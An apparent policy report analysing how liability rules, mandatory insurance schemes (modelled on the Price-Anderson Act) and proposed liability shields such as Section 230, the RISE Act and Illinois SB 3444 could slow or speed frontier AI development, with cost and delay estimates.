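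Several checks support their explanation. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Applications to market high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the preferred estimate, without a clear drop in demand as measured by the number of implant operations. The decline affected firms of every size, though the six largest were affected least. DuPont's research on polymers did not slow, because its other customers still wanted them.

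In 1998 the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance. They saw no later surge to make up for the missing inventions. If the shortfall averaged 36 percent from 1990 to 1998, the industry lost almost three years' worth of implant patents. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants. They estimate that patients, doctors and hospitals together bore most of this cost, and device makers bore the rest.

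### Why some liability can increase research

Across industries, liability often goes with more research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that low to moderate liability costs increased product research, while very high costs reduced it. At the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 percent. The study compares firms rather than following a change in the law, so part of the link may be that inventive firms sell newer and riskier products.

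Both results make sense if research can reduce future claims. Suppose a firm's product earns $50 million a year before liability, and a $4 million research programme would halve the claims against it. If claims cost $10 million, the research saves $5 million and the firm has a reason to do it. If claims cost $120 million, the firm would lose money even after halving them, so it drops both the product and the research.

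The aircraft and implant companies could do little to reduce their claims in this way. Cessna couldn't redesign an aircraft it had sold in 1950, and DuPont didn't control how Vitek used its polymer. A frontier developer can retrain its model or add safeguards, so moderate liability would probably lead it to invest in safety research before driving it out of business. Where that research also makes models more capable, liability could even speed up development.

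Liability can also delay products without delaying research. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), a later study of medical devices, examined lawsuits against the device makers themselves. It found that both the defendants and their competitors launched fewer new products in the categories involved, but it found no slowdown in patenting. An AI developer facing similar lawsuits might hold back a medical chatbot while continuing to train larger models.

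### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Liability did the most damage where it was large compared with what a company could earn from the product. If Anthropic had to spend 35 percent of its revenue on liability, as Lederle did, it would pay about $16 billion a year at its second-quarter 2026 revenue rate. Cutting its compute spending by that amount would delay the company by about eleven months, assuming fourfold annual growth. But Anthropic could draw on its cash or new investment instead, while the same percentage would hurt a small AI company much sooner.

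The lawsuits also had obvious plaintiffs and kept coming. People harmed by a plane crash or a failed jaw implant know which product to blame, and after hundreds of claims an insurer can estimate the cost of the next. AI causes some harms of this kind, such as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages self-harm. But there would be no such stream of claims before the kind of catastrophe that makes people want to slow frontier AI. Ordinary product liability would therefore burden everyday uses of AI most. Weil's punitive damages are meant to make liability deter catastrophic risk too.

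DuPont could easily stop supplying implant makers, and Cessna could fairly easily stop making light aircraft because it had other aircraft to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business. Google does, but leaving AI would mean giving up a technology that much of its future may depend on. Nvidia, the main chip supplier, is also unlikely to leave, since data centres provide most of its revenue. Insurers could leave more easily, as could cloud companies that earn little from AI.

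A frontier developer is also a supplier, however, like DuPont. It sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses and knows little about what many of them do with it. If courts made it pay for its customers' mistakes, it could refuse to serve medical or legal start-ups and keep its other customers. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because many of the firms are small and likely to go bankrupt when victims sue. The start-ups would then slow down, but the developer's own research might continue undisturbed, as DuPont's did.

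Old models should usually burden AI developers less than old planes burdened Cessna, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But it can't recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Unlimited liability for those copies would give a developer a strong reason to stop publishing weights, though it could still train models and sell access to them.

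Liability pressure may not last. Congress protected implant suppliers eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy, and aircraft makers won a law protecting them after campaigning for nearly a decade. Congress has also protected industries before lawsuits drove companies out, as with the nuclear liability cap and Section 230. Shortages helped the campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s, because legislators could see that children might go without vaccines and patients without heart valves. If liability forced AI companies to withdraw popular services, their customers would probably demand relief too, but delaying a model that nobody outside the company had used would attract much less sympathy.

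## The Price-Anderson Act and mandatory insurance for AI developers

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before the first full-scale American nuclear plant had opened. A government study that year estimated that the worst reactor accident could do $7 billion of property damage, but insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. Reactor manufacturers told Congress they would not build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. Under the act, the government promised up to $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million, and total liability was capped at $560 million.

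### How the three layers work today

The operator of a large nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of liability cover. The seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers only nuclear risks.

If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays towards the excess. Each owes up to about $166 million for every reactor it runs, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to nearly $16 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about $13 billion, roughly its value before an inflation adjustment in 2023.

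The first two layers together equal the cap on liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes this cap as the most insurance the industry can get. Trout and colleagues count the government as the third layer, but the act sets aside no money for that layer and only commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public.

The act also channels liability to the operator, whose insurance pays no matter who caused the accident. A victim could sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurers would pay. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants lose most of their usual defences and liability becomes nearly strict.

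The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is the largest test of the act so far. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all of it from the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so defendants kept their legal defences. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

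### The subsidy in the cap

Without the cap, operators would have to buy more insurance or bear more risk themselves. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. In 1998, two other economists corrected the calculation and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

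These estimates differ almost fortyfold because each depends on how often an accident would exceed the cap and by how much, and no accident in the United States has ever exceeded it. Trout and colleagues note that the government has so far made a small profit from the system's fees. Any insurer would be expected to make a profit before its first big claim.

### Faster reactors or safer ones

Supporters claim that the act got nuclear power started and that its insurance pool made plants safer. The first claim is convincing for the early plants, because the manufacturers had said they wouldn't build without liability protection. But a subsidy of less than 1 percent of costs can't have mattered much once the industry was established. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, even though the liability cap was still in force.

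The argument that this system improves safety starts with the second layer. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant, so it has a reason to care how its competitors run theirs. The insurers also employ engineers who inspect plants, and they adjust premiums based on the findings. To get cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies own, operators must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. The institute once showed a utility's board and the commission warnings that the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive lost his job.

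*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. Insurers probably helped, but nobody has separated their effect from other causes. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations only after Three Mile Island, 22 years after the act passed, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules. Operators had another reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

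### Trout's version for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar bargain for developers of frontier models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Legislators might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly liable for them up to a cap and would have to carry insurance, and victims could not sue anyone else.

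Trout argues that the liability cap is less generous to developers than it looks, because a developer can't pay more than it owns anyway. He would set the cap well above that amount and require insurance to cover the difference. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that raising it far beyond, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would do less instead. For someone who wants to slow frontier AI, that reduction in activity is a reason to raise the cap or leave it out.

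Compulsory insurance also helps when a developer underestimates the danger. The developer that races ahead of the others is likely to be the one that underestimates it most, a case of what economists call the winner's curse. Such a company may ignore a lawsuit that might come in ten years, but it has to pay this year's premium, which is based on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than its own.

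Trout has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes AIUC as a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC could gain business from a law that made AI insurance mandatory. Trout says the company did not fund the research described below.

### When insurers act as regulators

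Insurance can make a firm careless because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

According to people in the industry, insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million. Competition can discourage insurers from spending money to make a customer safer, because a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium and take the benefit. Specialist insurers and mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they cover, have the best records of reducing risk. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent small leaks has sometimes increased pollution, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced it.

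The liability rule also affects insurers' incentives to promote safety. Under negligence, an insurer with a monopoly may prefer the industry's safety standards to stay low, because courts judge each firm against them. After some computer break-ins, insurers' lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Strict liability removes much of the reason to withhold such findings.

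From all this Trout derives one mandate he thinks would fail and one he favours.

| | Mandate Trout expects to fail | Mandate Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
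| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives | Highly rated ones, but no pure captives |

A pure captive is an insurance company that covers only the firm that owns it. Google and Microsoft already have captives. Trout would bar them because a captive has no independence from its parent and would do nothing to restrain the race for market share. A poor credit rating also does a captive little harm, since it has no outside customers. Smaller developers without a captive would have to pay whatever outside insurers charged.

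A mandate that let developers buy coverage from insurers they own, known as captives, would hardly slow the developers that have one. Google would pay the premium to its own subsidiary, and the money would stay in the group unless a disaster happened.

### Pools, mutuals and bonds

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes keeping the three layers of the nuclear system but changing their roles. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The nuclear pool pays only after a very large accident, whereas Stetler's would pay regularly, so developers would bear its cost sooner. However, the largest losses would pass from the industry to taxpayers.

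In September 2026, Trout and AIUC founders Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual insurer for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout had argued earlier that premiums should depend on each developer's risk and level of activity, and that such a mutual could be independent because no single member would control its board.

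NEIL is the usual model for such a mutual, but it mainly insures power companies against damage to their own plants and the income they lose during shutdowns. Its members therefore protect their own property when they police each other, whereas an AI mutual would mostly compensate outsiders.

An AI insurance pool would also have very few members. To match the second layer of the nuclear system, five developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion, and a loss of $100 billion split equally would cost each of them $20 billion. Shares that large would give developers a strong reason to monitor one another, but a pool that small would spread the risk very little.

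A mutual could still slow development if it raised every member's premium as training runs grew, because each developer could then hold back without falling behind the others. Trout notes that American insurers are partly exempt from antitrust law, though the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor. But the members might equally vote to keep premiums low and standards easy to meet.

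*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put cash into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happened before the bond ended, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they would get their money back. Each developer's rate would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices.

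It is difficult to choose what should trigger a bond's payout. A court award is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow a quick payout but might not coincide with real harm. A bond could also pay out once AI losses across the whole industry passed some total, though careful developers would then share the cost of careless developers' failures.

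Reti and Weil estimate that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would initially provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful, because investors must put up the whole amount in advance and know much less about the models than the developers do. Such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market. An AI disaster would also probably bring down technology shares, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as the rest of their portfolio fell.

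### What $10 billion of cover would cost

An insurer or bond investor starts with the expected loss and adds a loading, an extra charge for uncertainty and for tying up capital. If C is the amount of cover, p the chance each year of having to pay all of it, and m the loading as a multiple of the expected loss, then:

**premium = C × p × (1 + m)**

Reti and Weil guess that expected losses on AI catastrophe bonds would be 2 percent a year and that investors would want a multiple of 4 to 6. For $10 billion of cover, the expected loss would be $200 million a year and the premium between $1 billion and $1.4 billion.

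The table uses a multiple of 5 and compares the premium with R&D compute spending of $24 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's recent rate. The delay calculation assumes fourfold annual growth and a fixed budget, with the whole premium coming out of R&D compute.

| Chance of a full loss each year | Premium | Share of R&D compute spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $60 million | 0.25% | less than a day |
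| 0.5% | $300 million | 1.25% | 3 days |
| 2% | $1.2 billion | 5% | 2 weeks |
| 10% | $6 billion | 25% | 2.5 months |

Even these estimates of the delay are probably too high. A premium of $1.2 billion is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash, so the company could pay it without giving up any chips. Trout likewise expects premiums under his proposed mandate to be high but thinks the major developers could afford them.

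The amount of cover also limits the premium. No developer would pay more than $10 billion a year for $10 billion of cover, and a premium of that size would delay Anthropic by less than five months. To slow a leading developer through premiums alone, a mandate would need to require far more cover.

The premium would slow small developers much more than large ones. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on R&D compute would lose 80 percent of that budget to a $1.2 billion premium, which would set it back about fourteen months. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's level of activity. The premium would then be closer to a tax on compute, and the leading developers would pay most of it.

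### What a refusal would do

Insurers might not sell $10 billion of catastrophe cover at any price. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. If a law required developers to buy $10 billion of cover from independent insurers before starting a training run, no frontier developer could legally start one.

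The law would then work as a ban, which Trout doesn't want. He calls a complete halt for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they don't. Insurance companies would have to share the risk through such an association, which would charge more than a mutual.

An insurer's refusal to cover a model is also weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. Insurers turn away risks they can't measure or lack the capital to cover, so they might refuse both careful and reckless developers. Once a mutual insurer or a government guarantee existed, both could resume development.

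Such a halt might be short. In 1957, when private insurers could not provide enough cover for reactors, Congress supplied public money and capped liability rather than let the industry wait. AI developers are much richer than the nuclear industry was then, and would probably have more influence. If the mandate applied only to releasing models, developers could also keep training new ones during the halt.

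### Insurers are already backing away

Most AI insurance coverage in the United States is currently accidental, because it comes from general policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. Rosanes reports that such policies may account for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. A few specialists sell AI policies, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

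CSIS warns that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, and that in the worst case the AI boom could come to "a screeching halt". The warning concerns companies that use AI and what may happen when their policies come up for renewal, since existing policies generally still cover AI. Anthropic, a developer, has kept training models without full insurance, and no law prevents it from doing so.

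Some evidence suggests that fear of losses already slows the use of AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption because of possible errors. In another survey they cite, more than 90 percent wanted insurance designed for frontier AI. AIUC led that report, so it had reason to look for such demand. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and found that exclusions were spreading alongside new AI policies. Most of these policies cover a particular danger rather than AI in general.

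The plan by Trout and colleagues, hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out what insurers would need to sell AI cover on a large scale. Its eight parts include a shared database of incidents, models of possible catastrophes, common safety standards and continuous monitoring. Insurers would test AI systems directly instead of waiting years for claims, much as they now hire hackers to probe a customer's computers. Trout and colleagues think businesses could then buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030. They want to help companies adopt AI with confidence, so the plan would probably speed up AI's spread if it worked.

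CSIS makes similar recommendations and also wants Congress to prepare a Price-Anderson-style guarantee for catastrophic losses. It wants insurance to speed up AI rather than slow it. A government that wanted to slow AI could leave the insurance gap open, but this would mainly slow hospitals and banks in adopting AI, and their injured customers might go uncompensated.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

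Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Trout replies that insurers faced the same problem with nuclear power. In the 1970s they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. AI systems are also much cheaper than reactors to test until they fail.

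The nuclear example is encouraging, but it rests on very few accidents, and reactors changed slowly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so an insurer's estimate of the risk could be out of date before the policy expired. Trout's own review of past catastrophes finds that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they have thought of them. But insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long Covid-19 lockdowns.

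One remedy is to make insurers consider more dangers. The US Treasury asks insurers every year to estimate what a hypothetical terrorist attack would cost them, and AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond to the Treasury's request, partly because most of them are required to.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Premiums for cyber insurance depend heavily on a customer's size and industry. A premium based on an AI developer's size would work like a compute tax. Trout concedes the difficulty of judging safety but answers that such a premium still discourages firms from doing too much of a risky activity.

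### Losses that arrive together

An insurer can cover a million houses because they rarely all burn at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one faulty model could injure customers of thousands of businesses at the same time. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He was much more worried about thousands of claims arriving together. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside model provider, though businesses can't control those losses.

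Channelling liability to the developer would help a little, because an insurer would know the most it could lose under a single policy and wouldn't have to guess how many of its policies a faulty model might affect. But someone would still have to provide that policy, and victims would get nothing above its limit unless the government paid.

The worst losses would be too large for any insurer. The health costs of Covid-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone, more than 600 times what the nuclear system can pay. Only the state could cover most of such a loss. Trout and colleagues want it to agree terms with developers beforehand, such as security requirements and a contribution to the cost. The government's guarantee for terrorism insurance after 2001 was simply a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful.

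Whether such a guarantee slowed frontier AI would depend on how much developers paid for it. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its liability is capped at $16 billion. Its expected liability is $16 million a year, and victims and taxpayers bear the other $984 million of expected damage. If the government charged the developer that $984 million and the developer took it from its R&D compute budget, the delay would be about eleven days at Anthropic's rate of spending. If the chance were 1 in 100, the charge would be almost $10 billion and the delay about four and a half months.

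## Section 230 and proposed liability shields for AI

The Price-Anderson Act limits what a reactor operator can owe, but the operator must buy insurance and help pay for other operators' accidents. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a liability shield, which removes a whole class of claims against internet companies instead of limiting how much they can owe. The companies don't have to buy insurance, pay into a fund or publish anything in exchange. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook, however much damage the lie does. Federal criminal law, intellectual property law and sex trafficking law still apply, as Tran notes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026).

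The leading early case is *Zeran v. America Online*. In 1995 someone posted messages on America Online (AOL) advertising T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The messages told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but more messages appeared. He argued that AOL should at least be liable for posts it knew about. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL, partly because making companies liable after a complaint would give them a reason to delete anything people complained about. Facebook relied on the same protection in 2020 to avoid a terrorism-related lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025).

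### Did Section 230 speed up the internet?

Section 230 may have helped internet companies grow by sparing them the cost of defending themselves. Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly supports the law, argues that its main value is in getting bad lawsuits dismissed as early as possible. Without that protection, DuPont spent about $60,000 per lawsuit in its implant cases. If a website spent that much on each lawsuit and one post in a million led to one, its legal costs would average 6 cents per post, so a site that earned a cent per post would lose money even if it won every case.

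The evidence that the law sped up growth is much weaker than this reasoning. Section 230 took effect in every state at once, so economists cannot compare protected American websites with unprotected ones, whereas they could compare implants with other medical devices. The web was also already growing quickly before Congress passed the law, and Amazon, Yahoo and eBay had all started by then.

Comparisons between countries also don't establish whether Section 230 helped American platforms grow. Since 2000, European Union law has protected websites that host other people's posts only if they act quickly once they know a post is illegal. The biggest Western social networks are American, which is consistent with Section 230 having helped. But American companies also had more venture capital, a large market with one main language, and looser privacy rules. They also grew large in Europe under European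 law. China holds platforms responsible for what their users post, yet Tencent and Alibaba grew very large there, with help from a government that blocked many foreign rivals.

Section 230 may now offer less protection. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. In Techdirt's view, the ruling removes the most important part of the law.

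### Why text written by AI may fall outside it

Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, no other person wrote the accusation. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that the law doesn't protect AI companies in such cases.

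According to GZERO Media, Jess Miers, as a lawyer for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued instead that users should bear the liability because a model's output depends entirely on what they ask for. A developer could also argue that its chatbot only remixes text that other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal counters this argument by citing the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, and people are still liable for libel.

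In two lawsuits over Facebook advertisements for a Chinese penny-stock scam, judges distinguished between spreading content and helping to create it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the court accepted Meta's Section 230 defence. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims said that Meta's AI tools had helped write the advertisements, and in March 2026 the court rejected the defence. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because the court later ruled that federal securities law blocked their claims, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the Section 230 ruling in *Bouck* unprecedented because the court accepted that text from an AI tool could be Meta's own creation. Using AI to moderate posts appears safer. Crowell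 & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 ruling that X, formerly Twitter, kept its Section 230 protection when it did so.

AI companies have tended to avoid raising Section 230 in chatbot cases. When ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without invoking it. Tran thinks the company had good reason, because a judge who considered the defence might decide that a chatbot's output isn't speech, and OpenAI would then lose its free-speech protection too. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a judge had already said that Character Technologies failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

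Ordinary law can also be applied against developers. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false accusations by Google's Bard chatbot, and said that ordinary defamation precedents governed the early stages of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

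Since Section 230 may not protect AI developers, some legislators have proposed new shields for them. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability for errors their AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. If a model recommended ten times the right dose and a doctor prescribed it, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

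To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, test results and limits. It would also have to publish the model's specification, including the hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The developer would have to give professionals clear warnings about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its protection for later harm caused by the missing update.

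The shield would cover negligence but not recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. Negligence would be covered because the bill's definition of an error includes false output whose harm "a reasonable developer could foresee".

Senator Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. But the bill would shift the cost of errors from developers to those professionals. Suppose doctors use a model for 10 million consultations a year, and one in 100,000 leads to an error that does $1 million of harm. The errors cost $100 million a year. A $20 million improvement that halved them would pay for itself if the developer were liable. With the shield, the developer would make the improvement only if doctors would pay more for a safer model. Doctors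 might also use the model less because they would bear the whole risk. The required disclosures would help doctors choose if the model cards showed which model was safer.

The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Illinois and California

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which proposed a liability shield for much larger disasters. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute to train would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without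 meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

In return, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill sets no minimum level of safety for a model, so a developer could write an undemanding protocol and still qualify. Meeting the conditions would probably cost the largest developers little, because California and New York already require them to disclose safety information, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

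The threshold also means that a developer could owe less when more people die. Suppose a developer carelessly lets its model help a terrorist build a chemical weapon. If the weapon kills 99 people and injures nobody else, the developer could owe $990 million at $10 million a life, but if it kills 100, the developer owes nothing. Gabriel Weil's plan would raise damages as an incident came closer to catastrophe, whereas SB 3444 would remove them once the catastrophe happened.

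OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026, saying that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Several AI policy experts told Wired that the bill was more extreme than those OpenAI had supported before (reprinted in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also includes criticism from Weil, who calls the approach "pretty indefensible", and from the law professor Anat Lior, who objects that the law doesn't usually require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May (General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different law, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

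California's SB 813 would give developers weaker protection and require more of them. The state's attorney general would license private organisations to audit developers, and a developer that passed could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The organisations could withdraw certificates, and the attorney general could shut down an organisation that became too lax. The bill was still a proposal when Haykel (2025) reviewed it in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

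Haykel worries that the auditors would compete for developers' business by being lenient. The attorney general might lack the expertise to notice, and a sound audit could be out of date within months. Because the scheme is voluntary, a reckless developer could stay out, but would then have no certificate to show a court.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. The law firm Proskauer compares this to Section 230 because both shield a company from liability when people misuse its product. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. The recommendation covers developers in general and, unlike the RISE Act, would not require them to publish anything in return.

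In a pending lawsuit against OpenAI, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The shooting was a third party's crime, but a plaintiff in such a case can also blame the developer for designing a chatbot that encourages violence. Tran warns that the framework leaves unclear the boundary between a third party's conduct and the developer's own. States might therefore pass only narrow rules, such as requiring a chatbot to respond properly to a suicidal user, and avoid broader duties to monitor how people use a model.

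Read literally, the White House shield also wouldn't apply if an AI system caused harm on its own, because no third party would have misused the system. SB 3444 would protect the developer in that case.

The framework isn't law, and Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later drafts moved away from a simple shield. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but they would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over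 the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### How much a shield could speed up AI

If liability slows a developer by costing it money, removing liability should speed it up only to the extent that the developer expected to pay. American courts have rarely made software companies pay for harm. Haykel notes that makers of self-driving cars escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash.

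The table shows how much time a shield would save for a leading developer that spends $24 billion a year on R&D compute and a small laboratory that spends $1.5 billion. It assumes fixed budgets, fourfold annual growth and legal costs that rise in proportion to compute.

| Expected legal costs each year | Leading developer gains | Small laboratory gains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | less than a day | 2 days |
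| $100 million | 1 day | 17 days |
| $1 billion | 11 days | 4 months |

A shield would do little for the leading developers at present, though it might help smaller companies. Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that denying all generative AI the protection of Section 230 would lead some smaller companies to decide the legal risk was too great. If courts began to award billions of dollars a year, the shield would become valuable to the leading developers too. Congress protected aircraft makers and implant suppliers after lawsuits had already cut production and research. Lawsuits haven't yet slowed AI, so a shield passed now would mostly be preventive.

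Immunity for catastrophes would save a developer little, because no developer could pay the full damages. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage and could pay only $131 billion, the amount of cash Anthropic holds. Its expected payment is $131 million a year, and removing it would speed the developer up by about a day and a half. But immunity would also eliminate the roughly $65 million a year that the developer would otherwise save from a safety measure that halved the risk.

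The effect on release dates could be larger. A developer that feared a negligence suit might test a new model for two months because a court would expect it to. Under SB 3444, it could write a protocol that required two weeks of tests and release the model six weeks earlier. The earlier release would speed up research only if the extra sales paid for more compute.

### Openness, certainty and who pays

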